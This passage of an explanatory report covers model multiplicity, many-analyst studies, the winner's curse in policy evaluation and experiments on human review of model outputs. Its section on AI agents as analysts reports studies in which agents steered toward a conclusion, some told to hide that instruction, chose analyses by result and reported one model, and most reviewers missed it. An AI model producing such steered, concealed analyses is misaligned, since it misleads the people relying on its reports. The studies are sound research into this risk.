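Singh and Castillo then collected 78 scoring systems that were all within about one percentage point of the best they had found. On average, a pair of these systems agreed on 91% of the test group, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of it. The points for each fact varied widely, so different scoring rules often produced the same predictions. The systems disagreed mostly about people whose scores were near the threshold.

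To judge whether 91% is high, Singh and Castillo worked out the lowest agreement possible for any number of models. If *r* out of *K* models are wrong about a person, then *r*(*K* − *r*) pairs of models disagree about that person. The total number of disagreements is highest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible across people. For two models with 10% error, the lowest possible agreement is 80%, which matches the 200 disagreements in 1,000 from the earlier example. For a large number of models with average error *L*, it is close to 1 − 2*L*(1 − *L*). The typical new scoring system has an error of about 35%, which gives a minimum of about 54%. The observed 91% is far higher, so the 78 systems evidently made mostly the same mistakes.

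They also tested a rule for the disputed cases that gives each person the lowest risk score from any of the 78 models, so one favourable model is enough for a low-risk label. They argue that doubt should favour the prisoner when a high score can lead to harsher treatment. Compared with a typical single model, the rule reduced the false positive rate from 43% to 28% but raised the share of missed reoffenders from 17% to 31%. In the test group, it wrongly labelled roughly 200 fewer people as likely to return and missed 77 more who did return.

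Balanced accuracy stayed about the same, at 70.6%, so the rule mainly exchanged one kind of error for the other. Part of its success may also be specific to these data. The researchers could not yet confirm which of the people released recently would stay out of prison, so for those years the training data included only people who had returned. As a result, reoffenders made up about 55% of the training data but 29% of the test group. Models trained on such data tend to predict too many returns, and any rule that lowers the scores will partly correct this.

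### Why the measurements differ

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The table compares them on the share of cases in which any model dissented.

| Study | How the researchers found the models | Cases with any disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Marx and colleagues | Searched for near-best linear models that would change a prediction | 44% |
| Lockfisch and colleagues | Trained 50 copies of each network from different random starts | 1.2% to 50% |
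| Singh and Castillo | Searched for accurate scoring systems with small gaps between groups | About 30% |

On this measure, the recidivism result is in the middle of the medical range. It looks milder mainly because Singh and Castillo emphasise the average agreement between two models, which is nearly always higher than the agreement among all of them. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) shows the same effect in forecasting. On most of its data sets, for almost every forecast, some pair of near-best models differed by more than half of the best model's average error, but a single pair differed that much on only about half of the forecasts.

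The results also depend on how researchers find the models. Marx and colleagues used exact optimisation to look for competitors that would change a prediction, so their figures describe changes that could happen. The other two studies describe the models that a particular training procedure happened to produce. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that their 78 systems can't show whether some other good model would change a given prisoner's label.

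They suggest that their extra requirements may also have reduced disagreement. Every system had to have similar error rates across groups, and no unfavourable fact could lower a person's score. These rules exclude many models that would pass on accuracy alone. The suggestion is plausible, but confirming it would require a comparison with and without the rules.

How much near-best models disagree also depends on how "near-best" is defined. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) measured disagreement among models that were near-best on training loss, on AUROC or on calibration, and the results differed by measure. An organisation that cares only about ranking people should therefore compare models that rank them about equally well.

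That study also found that disagreement between models can affect some groups much more than others. For predictions of rearrest, ambiguity was 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. An overall percentage would not have shown that nearly every Hispanic person's prediction depended on the choice of model. An agency has to compare its own candidate models on its own population, group by group, because it can't rely on a figure from another study to tell how arbitrary its own choice is.

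### Different analysts with the same data

Before anyone ranks the candidate models, analysts decide which records to drop, which variables to include and how to code them. Researchers have studied how much these choices matter by giving many teams the same data and the same question. In most of these studies, the teams test whether one thing affects another rather than predict what will happen to a particular person, but they face many of the same choices.

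In a well-known example, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams survey data on immigration and support for social policy, and the teams disagreed on the direction of the effect.

These questions may have been unusually contentious. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) reports a broader test, with 504 reanalyses of claims from 100 published studies. About 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Effect sizes were less stable, and only 34% of the estimates came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original.

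Analysts who rated themselves as more expert were no closer to the original results. Conclusions from experiments held up better than conclusions from observational data, which agencies and hospitals normally use to build predictive models.

### AI agents as analysts

AI agents, language models that write and run code on their own, have made it practical to run such studies thousands of times. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) gave agents the red-card question and two others: whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and whether people who watch more television news have political views that fit their stated ideology more closely. Each agent received the data, the hypothesis and an exact definition of the quantity to estimate, and made the remaining choices itself.

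A separate AI auditor read the full record of each of the 4,946 analyses and passed 67% of them. The analyses that passed still reached conflicting conclusions, with both positive and negative estimates on the television question.

Bertran and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the question, between agents told to be sceptical and agents told to find the strongest possible support and to keep that instruction out of their reports. This gap therefore measures deliberate steering more than honest differences of opinion. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the most extreme instructions and 21% of the sceptical ones, which narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it. Just telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

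In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing views on four questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. The agents' conclusions tended to follow their assigned views. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap among 42 human teams with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even after the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection with the answers.

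The difference between the two studies may come from how much the agents searched. Each of Miao and colleagues' agents had to try 100 models over ten rounds and then report one. The anti-immigration and pro-immigration agents got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged over the next nine. For example, one anti-immigration agent accepted a negative result as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent with essentially the same result decided that differences between countries were distorting it and added more controls. The gap widened further when the agents chose which model to report.

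Reviewers mostly could not see the problem. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the 160 reports, and in a sample of 40, 78% of the reports got a pass from most of the human experts who read them. The reviewers received a summary of the final analysis, without the other 99 attempts. The human experts also agreed only weakly with one another. A model reviewer who sees only the winning candidate is in the same position, because each step can be defensible even if someone chose the steps because of the result they produced.

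Asking agents to review one another may not help much either. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 AI agents test six hypotheses on the same stock-market data. Written peer reviews barely changed the spread of the agents' estimates. The estimates moved much closer together after the agents read the five top-rated reports, but largely because the agents copied those reports.

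Much of the original spread came from a few identifiable choices. For trading volume, 95% of the variation depended on whether an agent counted dollars or shares. The agents also tried a narrower range of methods than human teams had, so agreement among AI analysts could simply reflect a tendency to choose the same methods.

Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng followed up Bertran and colleagues' work in *ForkSCOPE* (September 2026) by tracing where the red-card analyses diverged. They used a language model to extract the decisions from the code of 204 AI analyses and 19 by human teams, and found 317 points at which analysts could choose differently. They called only 17 of these pivotal, meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses faced the choice and were genuinely split on it. The method for calculating standard errors had the strongest association with the verdict on whether referees were biased.

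This suggests that a reviewer could concentrate on a short list of choices, although those 17 predicted only about a quarter of the variation in the verdicts. The reviewer would need the code to make such a list, because the written reports alone revealed about 64% of the decisions in the AI analyses and 53% of those in the human ones. The total of 317 is approximate, since repeated runs on the same input gave between 281 and 317. But when Balaji and colleagues rebuilt the list from scratch, every choice that had arisen in at least a quarter of the analyses appeared again.

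## Why the top-ranked policy looks better than it is

An organisation that compares several policies and adopts the one with the highest estimated benefit should expect a smaller benefit than estimated. This is the winner's curse, and it happens even if nobody exaggerates and every estimate is right on average. New data can correct it in simple cases, but the correction is much harder when the estimate comes from a model's predictions of how people would have fared under decisions that nobody made.

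### Twenty policies that do nothing

Suppose an employment agency tests 20 ways of helping people find work, each in its own randomised trial, and none of them has any effect. Each trial estimates the change in the employment rate with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The highest of 20 such estimates is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero, so the top-ranked policy appears to raise employment by about 3.7 points. There is also a 40% chance that at least one policy shows a statistically significant gain when tested on its own.

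Picking the policy with the highest estimate introduces bias even though each trial is unbiased, because a policy is more likely to rank first when chance has raised its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this bias arises whenever people choose by noisy estimates and accept the winning estimate without adjusting it.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof for unbiased estimates. Call the policy with the highest estimate W and the policy that is truly best B. W's estimate is at least as high as B's, and W's true value is no higher than B's, so W's estimate exceeds W's true value by at least as much as B's estimate exceeds B's true value. That excess averages zero for B because the estimates are unbiased, so it averages at least zero for W, and more than zero unless the best policy always ranks first.

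The size of the curse depends on how many options there are and how much they differ. With three equally good options, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average, and with ten, by 1.54. Real differences between the options reduce the overestimate, but more slowly than the 2006 article reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after finding an error in their simulation. If three options are one standard error apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard errors, not the 0.22 originally reported, even though the best option ranks first 73% of the time.

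The problem is milder in rankings of predictive models, because the candidates are usually tested on the same cases, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together. Suppose 20 models are all truly 85% accurate, and any two of them disagree on 8% of 10,000 shared test cases. The top-ranked model will score about 85.4% on average. If each model were tested on its own 10,000 cases, the top score would average about 85.7%.

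### A winner that was clearly ahead

A disappointing result after a promising trial doesn't prove that the winner's curse was the cause. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) looked at JOBSTART, a 1980s trial of job training for young high-school dropouts at 13 US sites. At 12 sites, the effects on earnings were small and statistically insignificant. At the thirteenth, in San Jose, trainees earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years. The US Department of Labor then tried the San Jose model at 12 new sites, where trainees earned about $1,100 less than the control group, a difference well within the margin of error.

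Andrews and colleagues ran simulations based on the JOBSTART figures. The top site's estimate was too high nearly 90% of the time, typically by almost $2,000, and the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only about 80% of the time. Yet when they corrected the actual estimate for San Jose, the top site, it changed by no more than $3. San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that luck was unlikely to have decided the ranking.

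They concluded that the programme had worked better in San Jose than at the new sites, perhaps because of its close ties with local employers. They had to reconstruct the standard errors because the original data were no longer accessible, but the conclusion held for any plausible error in the reconstruction. The important quantity is the winner's lead relative to the noise in the estimates, so more data does not help much if the leading options are very close together.

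### Testing the winner on new data

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again. If the employment agency runs a second trial of its "best" policy, the average result will be zero, the correct value, because luck in the first trial doesn't affect the second.

An agency that can't afford a second trial can split its data, choosing a policy with one half and estimating its benefit with the other. This prevents the selection from inflating the estimate, but the choice is worse because it uses less information. In the JOBSTART simulations, choosing with half the data reduced the true effect of the chosen site by $514 on average, or more than a quarter.

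Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction instead, which pulls each estimate towards what seemed plausible before seeing the data. If the agency thinks the true effects of such policies vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the noise, it should halve every estimate. This works on average if the prior belief is right. Analysts can estimate the prior from the data when there are many options, but they usually assume it is bell-shaped. Andrews and colleagues tested this approach on estimates of how much US neighbourhoods improve children's later incomes. The resulting intervals contained the true value from 1% to a little over 80% of the time, depending on the city.

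A correction that doesn't require a prior reduced the average advantage of the top-ranked neighbourhoods from 12.3 to 10.3 percentile points of adult income, so most of the apparent benefit remained.

All these remedies assume that the agency has an unbiased estimate for each option. It has these estimates if it tried each option on a random group of people, but it often lacks one for a policy that makes a different choice for each person.

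### Outcomes that nobody observed

The selective-labels problem also affects tests of a new policy, because records show only the results of the decisions that were made. If a resettlement agency sent a refugee to Denver, no record shows whether that refugee would have found work in Atlanta.

Model-based evaluation fills the gap with predictions. Let *x*ᵢ be the data about person *i*, π(*x*ᵢ) the action the new policy would choose, and *Q*(*x*ᵢ, *a*) the model's prediction of the outcome if person *i* received action *a*. The estimated value of the policy for *N* people is

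*V*(model) = (1/*N*) Σ *Q*(*x*ᵢ, π(*x*ᵢ))

The winner's curse affects every person's decision. Suppose every refugee has a 35% chance of finding work in any of 43 cities, and the model's prediction for each city is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of the 43 predictions averages about 46%. A policy that sends each refugee to the city with the highest prediction therefore appears to raise employment by 11 points, although the choice of city makes no difference.

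For *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) searched the journal *Management Science* for this method. They found 55 articles from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model from data, used it to optimise decisions and reported an improvement. Of these, 53 relied on model-based evaluation, and 35 evaluated the policy with the same model used to choose it. Only nine gave a confidence interval for the improvement.

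Many of the articles offered no justification. Among those that did, 25 cited the model's accuracy, 19 cited stable results when the data changed slightly, and 7 cited good calibration. The survey covers only articles in one journal that reported a headline gain, so it doesn't show how common the method is elsewhere. It also doesn't show that any particular gain was false.

### How an accurate model can mislead

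Splitting the data only partly solves this problem. One model can choose the policy, and a second model, trained on different people, can evaluate it. The second model won't share the first one's random errors. But if both models make the same systematic errors, the errors that favored the chosen policy will also inflate its evaluation.

The remaining bias is the evaluating model's average error over the actions that the new policy chooses. A normal accuracy test measures the error over the actions that people chose in the past, so a model can do very well on that test and still do badly on the new actions. Bastani and colleagues prove this with two examples, to which we have added the numbers below.

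In the first example, the model is misspecified, meaning it has the wrong form to describe reality. A hospital gives patients random doses, between 0 and 100 milligrams, of a drug. The benefit rises steadily to 100 points at 99 milligrams, then drops steeply to zero at 100. The hospital has unlimited data and fits a straight line that starts at zero.

The line explains 96% of the variation in benefit, and at 100 milligrams it predicts a benefit of 99.5. If the hospital chooses the dose with the highest prediction, it will choose 100 milligrams, which has no benefit. A second model trained on new patients would produce the same line and appear to confirm the prediction. A rough calibration check would barely reveal the error, since in the top tenth of doses the average prediction is 94.5 and the average benefit is 90.9.

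A sudden drop like this is unusual, and a plot of the data would show it. But real models use dozens of variables, and no plot can show every rare combination of them. An optimiser searches for the combinations with the highest predictions, which may well be the ones where the model is most wrong.

In the second example, the model has the right form, but its training includes regularisation, a standard way to avoid fitting noise by penalising large coefficients. Refugees go to city A or city B at random, but nearly all go to B. Each refugee has a job-readiness score, and the scores average zero. The true outcome is ten times the score in both cities, so nobody gains from a different placement.

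The model has one coefficient for the score in both cities and another that applies only in B. Since almost everyone was in B, the data show clearly that the two coefficients add up to ten, but not how to divide that total between them. The penalty is the sum of the squared coefficients. Ten and zero would give a penalty of 100, while five and five would give 50, so the fitted model has two coefficients of about five.

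The model's predictions are then right in B but wrong in A, where it multiplies the score by five instead of ten. For a refugee with a score of −1, it predicts −10 in B and −5 in A, so the policy sends everyone with a negative score to A. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the model-based evaluation shows an average gain of about 2 points, although the true gain is zero. A model trained on fresh data would have the same pattern of coefficients, so the false gain would also look stable.

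These examples prove that accuracy, calibration, random assignment and split data are not enough to guarantee an unbiased estimate. They don't show how large the bias usually is. In the second example, having more refugees in A would eventually remove the bias, so the proof makes A rarer as the data grow. The new policy can also send half of all refugees to A. If A was rare because it had few places, that limit would also restrict the new policy and keep the false gain small.

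### Inverse probability weighting

Inverse probability weighting (IPW) evaluates a new policy without using predictions. It uses data only from people who received the action the new policy would have chosen for them, and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to receive it.

Suppose an agency randomly gave 20% of 1,000 jobseekers training and the other 80% help with job applications. It is now considering a policy of training the 400 people under 30 and helping the 600 who are older with applications. By chance, 80 of the younger people received training, and 32 of them found work. Of the older people, 480 received application help, and 144 of them found work.

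Each younger person who received training had a one-in-five chance of it and so represents five people. Each older person who received application help represents 1.25. The new policy would therefore have put about 32 × 5 + 144 × 1.25 = 340 people in work, or 34%. In general,

*V*(IPW) = (1/*N*) Σ *m*ᵢ*y*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ

where *y*ᵢ is the outcome for person *i*, *p*ᵢ is the probability of the action that person *i* received, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if the new policy would have chosen that action and 0 if not.

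The inverse probability weighting (IPW) estimate is right on average if the agency knows the probability of each past action, didn't use the same outcomes to design the policy, and one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Every action that the new policy might choose must also have had some chance of being chosen in the past. A benefit agency that has only ever investigated its highest-scoring claims can't use IPW to evaluate a policy of investigating lower-scoring ones.

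The main weakness is high variance. If six more of the 80 younger trainees had found work, the estimate would have risen from 34% to 37%. The variance is much higher when there are more options. With 43 equally likely cities, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would by chance have gone where the new policy would send them, and each would count 43 times. If about a third of them had jobs, the standard error would be roughly 10 percentage points.

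Augmented IPW reduces the noise by starting from a model's predictions and using the matching cases to correct them:

*V*(AIPW) = (1/*N*) Σ [*Q*(*x*ᵢ, π(*x*ᵢ)) + *m*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *Q*(*x*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ))/*p*ᵢ]

where *a*ᵢ is the action that person *i* received. Suppose a model predicts that 50% of younger people will find work after training, and 30% of older people after application help. Model-based evaluation would then promise 380 people in work. But the model expected 40 of the 80 younger trainees to find work, and only 32 did. Each of the eight missing jobs counts five times, which reduces the total to 340. If the assignment probabilities are right, a bad model makes this estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

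### The refugee-matching dispute

US resettlement agencies decide where to send refugees who have no family ties there. In 2018, Bansak and colleagues proposed in *Science* that agencies should predict each refugee's chance of employment in each location and then choose the assignment with the highest predicted total employment, within the number of places available. They reported employment gains of 40% to 75% in a model-based evaluation using US and Swiss data. Ahani and colleagues reported gains of roughly 20% to 40% for a similar US system in 2021. Several countries have since used such systems to place thousands of refugees.

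Bastani and colleagues tested the evaluation method on simulated refugees whose overall expected employment was the same under every assignment. The simulated refugees had the same mix of ages, nationalities and other characteristics as those in the 2018 study. Each refugee's chance of employment was the average of a personal score and a location score. Every location was full, so one refugee could move to a better location only if another took the worse place and lost just as much.

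Each simulation trained models on data from 33,000 past refugees and assigned 1,000 new refugees to 43 locations. The algorithm and evaluation method from the 2018 study showed a gain of around 60%, none of which was real. Two other types of model produced smaller false gains. All three types of model passed the usual checks of accuracy and calibration.

Ahani and colleagues had also checked their policy with models retrained on resampled data. In the simulation, this check did not reduce the false gain for the type of model they had used, but it reduced it for the 2018 type and nearly removed it for the third. Bastani and colleagues warn against choosing a type of model on this basis, because other versions of the simulation gave different results. IPW was right on average but too noisy to be useful with 1,000 refugees.

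They argue that the danger is greatest with a medium amount of data. With little data, models are visibly unreliable, and with a lot, IPW is precise enough to check their estimates. In between, the model looks trustworthy and its estimates are precise, but IPW, the unbiased check, is too noisy to show whether they are wrong.

The simulation shows that this kind of evaluation can report a large gain when there is none. It doesn't show that the real policies were ineffective, as Bastani and colleagues say. The exaggeration was probably also smaller for the real models than for the simulated ones. On the original US data, the method reported a gain of 13.2 percentage points from a base of 33.7%, or about 39%. Even if that entire gain were false, it would be smaller than the 60% in the simulation.

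Bastani and colleagues had shared their criticism privately before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues responded in May 2026 with *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, which reports IPW and augmented IPW estimates from real US data. They first used the exact predictions and assignments from the 2018 study, then new models and all of the agency's 2016 placements, which had an employment rate of 34.2%.

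They also varied the method in three ways. In the "pooled" analyses, they combined locations that had each received under 1% of refugees and placed people among them at random, which reduces noise. In the "estimated" analyses, they let the probability of each location depend on the refugee's characteristics. In the "one at a time" analyses, the algorithm placed refugees as they arrived instead of all at once. The table gives the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

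| Analysis | Model-based | IPW | Augmented IPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| Original, pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| Original, estimated | 13.2 | 13.0 (0.6 to 25.3) | 11.0 (−1.2 to 23.1) |
| Original, pooled and estimated | 12.5 | 20.7 (10.6 to 30.9) | 17.5 (8.0 to 27.1) |
| 2016 | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
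| 2016, pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |
| 2016, estimated | 8.4 | 8.3 (1.1 to 15.5) | 8.6 (3.1 to 14.0) |
| 2016, one at a time | 6.8 | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) |
| 2016, one at a time, pooled | 6.5 | 10.3 (0.3 to 20.3) | 14.5 (6.2 to 22.9) |
| 2016, one at a time, estimated | 6.8 | 17.8 (1.2 to 34.4) | 19.7 (0.4 to 39.0) |

All 20 of the IPW and augmented IPW estimates are positive, and 13 of their intervals exclude zero. Bansak and colleagues also tried a version of augmented IPW that replaces the historical probabilities with the share of matches observed at each location. Its estimates range from 8.0 to 14.7 points, and all their intervals exclude zero. These results are not independent, because they reuse the same refugees and the two periods overlap. Still, they make it likely that the algorithm would have raised employment.

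The size of the gain is much less certain. In the first row, the augmented IPW interval includes a loss of 4.5 points and a gain of 23.6, so the true gain could be zero or nearly twice what the model predicted. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results. The evidence in that row is too weak to establish this. The pooled analyses support the conclusion better, but even there the augmented IPW interval includes a true gain of 1.4 points, when the model predicted 12.5.

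Their claim that the model-based estimates were not consistently too high is better supported, because augmented IPW gave a higher figure than the models did in seven of the ten analyses. They suggest that regularisation pulled the models' predictions towards the average, so the models found good matches but underestimated how good those matches were. If so, regularisation had the opposite effect here from the one in the two-city example. An analyst can't tell from the method alone whether a model-based estimate is too high or too low.

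The re-analysis also depends on how the agency placed refugees in the past. Bansak and colleagues describe these placements as quasi-random, based on checks of the data and conversations with the agency. If caseworkers sometimes used information outside the file to send people where they would do well, IPW would be biased too. The intervals for the "estimated" analyses may also be too narrow, because Bansak and colleagues' variance formulas assume the probabilities are known.

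Bastani and colleagues have shown that the method is unsafe in general, and Bansak and colleagues have shown that it probably didn't create the gain in one application. Another agency could not rely on the second finding for its own model and data. A trial that placed some refugees by algorithm and others in the usual way would measure the gain directly.

### Policies designed for later testing

A good policy can be nearly impossible to verify when it differs so much from past practice that few past cases match it. An earlier paper, *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025), proposes accounting for the later test when designing the policy. Its method looks for policies with the best combinations of predicted gain and expected *z*-score, which is the gain divided by the standard error of its IPW estimate.

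A randomised trial of text messages encouraging about 680,000 US pharmacy patients to get a flu vaccine compared 22 messages with no message. A model trained on about 475,000 of the patients predicted that sending each patient the message predicted to work best for them would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. Inverse probability weighting (IPW) on the other 203,000 patients put the increase at 3.5%, which was not statistically significant. Only about 4.5% of these test patients, roughly 9,000 people, had happened to receive the message that this policy would have chosen.

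The new method produced a policy with a similar estimated gain that was significant at the 95% level. For about half the patients, the policy picked at random from several messages instead of always sending the same one, which increased the overlap with the original trial. A more cautious policy, which picked at random for every patient, had only half the estimated gain, but that gain was significant at the 99% level. Such policies work mostly by dropping the messages that seem bad for a patient, which is easier than finding the best one.

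These significance levels may be somewhat too favorable. Bastani and colleagues advise users to settle on one policy before testing it, but seem to have chosen these two from a range of policies partly by their test results, which would bring back a little of the winner's curse. In a separate simulation where no placement could help the refugees, the method correctly found no policy with a significant gain.

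Other researchers reduce the noise by grouping similar options, so that each group has more past cases, or by choosing the policy with the best pessimistic estimate instead of the best average one. These approaches also give up some possible benefit to get a result that an organisation can check. The random element may be a bigger obstacle in practice. Few patients will mind if their reminder is chosen at random, but a benefit agency would find it harder to explain to a claimant why it had decided at random whether to investigate them.

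## Laboratory experiments on people who review model outputs

Organisations that can't be sure they chose a good model often rely on staff to catch its mistakes one case at a time. Researchers have tested this kind of review in more than a hundred laboratory experiments, most of which compare people's decisions with and without a model's advice. On average the advice makes people more accurate, but they rarely outperform a model that is better than they are on their own.

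### Discriminatory advice

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would stop a model from discriminating. They first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then showed 12 pairs of these people to each of 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who chose which person in each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had solved more sums or repaid more money.

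About a third of the professionals chose alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" model, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" model that left out both. The researchers told the professionals which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair and generic models equally often, but neither very often. Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But this weak influence was enough to change the results. Professionals who chose alone favoured women, those with the fair model favoured neither sex, and those with the generic model favoured men. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

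*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, but it tested people's willingness to resist a biased model more than their ability to notice one. The professionals already knew about the bias, and most would have earned more by following either model completely. In later interviews, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and would not challenge its guidelines.

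Participants in a US experiment were not told about any bias and followed the advice much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to read five résumés in four minutes and pick three candidates for interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other racial group. The fifth was clearly unsuitable. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so they could control the bias.

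With no advice or neutral advice, participants showed no significant preference for either group. When the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other, about 90% of shortlists for high-status jobs and about 85% of those for low-status jobs contained more people from the recommended group. Some participants who called the recommendations poor still made different choices after seeing them.

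The 90% figure partly reflects the design. Participants had to leave out one of four good candidates, so following the AI did not lower the quality of their shortlist, and a shortlist with both recommended candidates and one of the others counted as favouring the recommended group. They also had little chance of noticing the bias, because each saw only four shortlists and a single recommendation of two white candidates would not look odd. A recruiter who reviews vacancies one at a time could miss such a bias for years, but someone reviewing the model could find it by counting a few hundred recommendations by race.

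### Do reviewers make predictions more accurate?

Green tested how people use risk scores before proposing that institutions should review algorithms. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 US online workers to read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimate how likely each was to miss court or be arrested again before trial. Some of the workers also saw a model's estimate. The researchers paid all the workers according to their accuracy.

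Seeing the model's estimates made workers more accurate, but they would have done better still by copying the estimates. Among defendants who caused no problems, workers without the model wrongly labelled 17.7% as high-risk, workers with it wrongly labelled 14.8%, and the model alone would have wrongly labelled 10.1%. A broader measure of accuracy gave the same ranking. Only 24% of the workers who saw the estimates did better than the model.

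The workers' ratings of the model's accuracy had no significant relationship with how well it had done on their 25 defendants, and workers who were more confident in their own predictions tended to do worse. They also responded to the model differently by race, which a test of the model alone would not have revealed. When the model's estimate was higher than people's unaided guesses, it influenced the workers about 26% more if the defendant was Black.

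Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, looked at which recommendations people correct. They asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how US school pupils had ranked in a maths test. Each participant received a recommended answer from either a statistical model or another person. Some had to accept it, while others could change it. Those who could change it did so 63% of the time, which raised the average error slightly, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points.

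They were also less likely to correct the worst recommendations. They changed 60% of those in the worst quarter and 64% of the rest, and they made smaller changes to the bad ones. This was probably because participants saw only the facts that the model had used, not because they were careless. A large error probably meant that a pupil had done much better or worse than those facts suggested, for a reason that the screen didn't show (a "broken leg", in Meehl's terms).

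### False matches between faces

Comparing faces may suit human reviewers better, because people and software partly rely on different features. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested 801 volunteers with no training in the task. Each looked at 12 pairs of photographs chosen with one of four commercial face-recognition algorithms. Nine pairs showed different people whom the algorithm would wrongly match at one of three security settings, and three showed the same person.

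The volunteers caught over 90% of the false matches from the loosest setting and about 80% of those from the strictest. A stricter algorithm makes fewer false matches, but the people it still confuses look more alike. Even so, the strictest setting leaves far fewer false matches after review. In a million comparisons of different people, the loosest setting would produce up to about 1,000 false matches and the strictest about 10. If reviewers missed 8.5% of the first group and 21% of the second, as the volunteers did, about 85 false matches would remain at the loosest setting and 2 at the strictest.

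The volunteers also rejected many correct matches, recognising only 67% of the pairs that showed the same person, although the researchers had picked difficult ones. Three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged volunteers to answer "different". The volunteers never saw the algorithm's decision. Reviewers at work often know that the software has reported a match, which could make them more likely to accept a false one.

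The four algorithms were similarly accurate, but reviewers missed nearly twice as many false matches from some as from others. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that agencies should consider this when they choose an algorithm. The idea is sensible, but the evidence is weak because the experiment used only three false matches per algorithm at each setting. A few unusually similar faces could have produced the difference. An agency could run a larger test by giving its own reviewers a sample of each candidate model's errors.

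### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an example, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

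Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm even when it predicts better than the alternative. According to *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, well-known experiments found this aversion in people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes, and giving them even slight control over the algorithm's output reduced it. People seem to forgive other people's errors more easily than an algorithm's.

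Reviewers' earlier experience with a model probably explains part of the difference. The radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, while people in the aversion experiments had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Sele and Chugunova's participants received no information about results during the task. They chose the model over an equally accurate person 66% of the time, and 73% of the time if they could change its answers. In other experiments, people responded little in either direction. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes one in which people changed their predictions about defendants in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

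A reviewer can also appear to have both automation bias and algorithm aversion when the underlying problem is that they can't tell right predictions from wrong ones. Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 90 right, and the reviewer overrides 20 of the 100 at random. On average, 18 of those were right and 2 were wrong, so accuracy falls from 90% to 74%. The reviewer has accepted 8 of the model's 10 errors, which looks like automation bias, and rejected 18 correct predictions, which looks like algorithm aversion.

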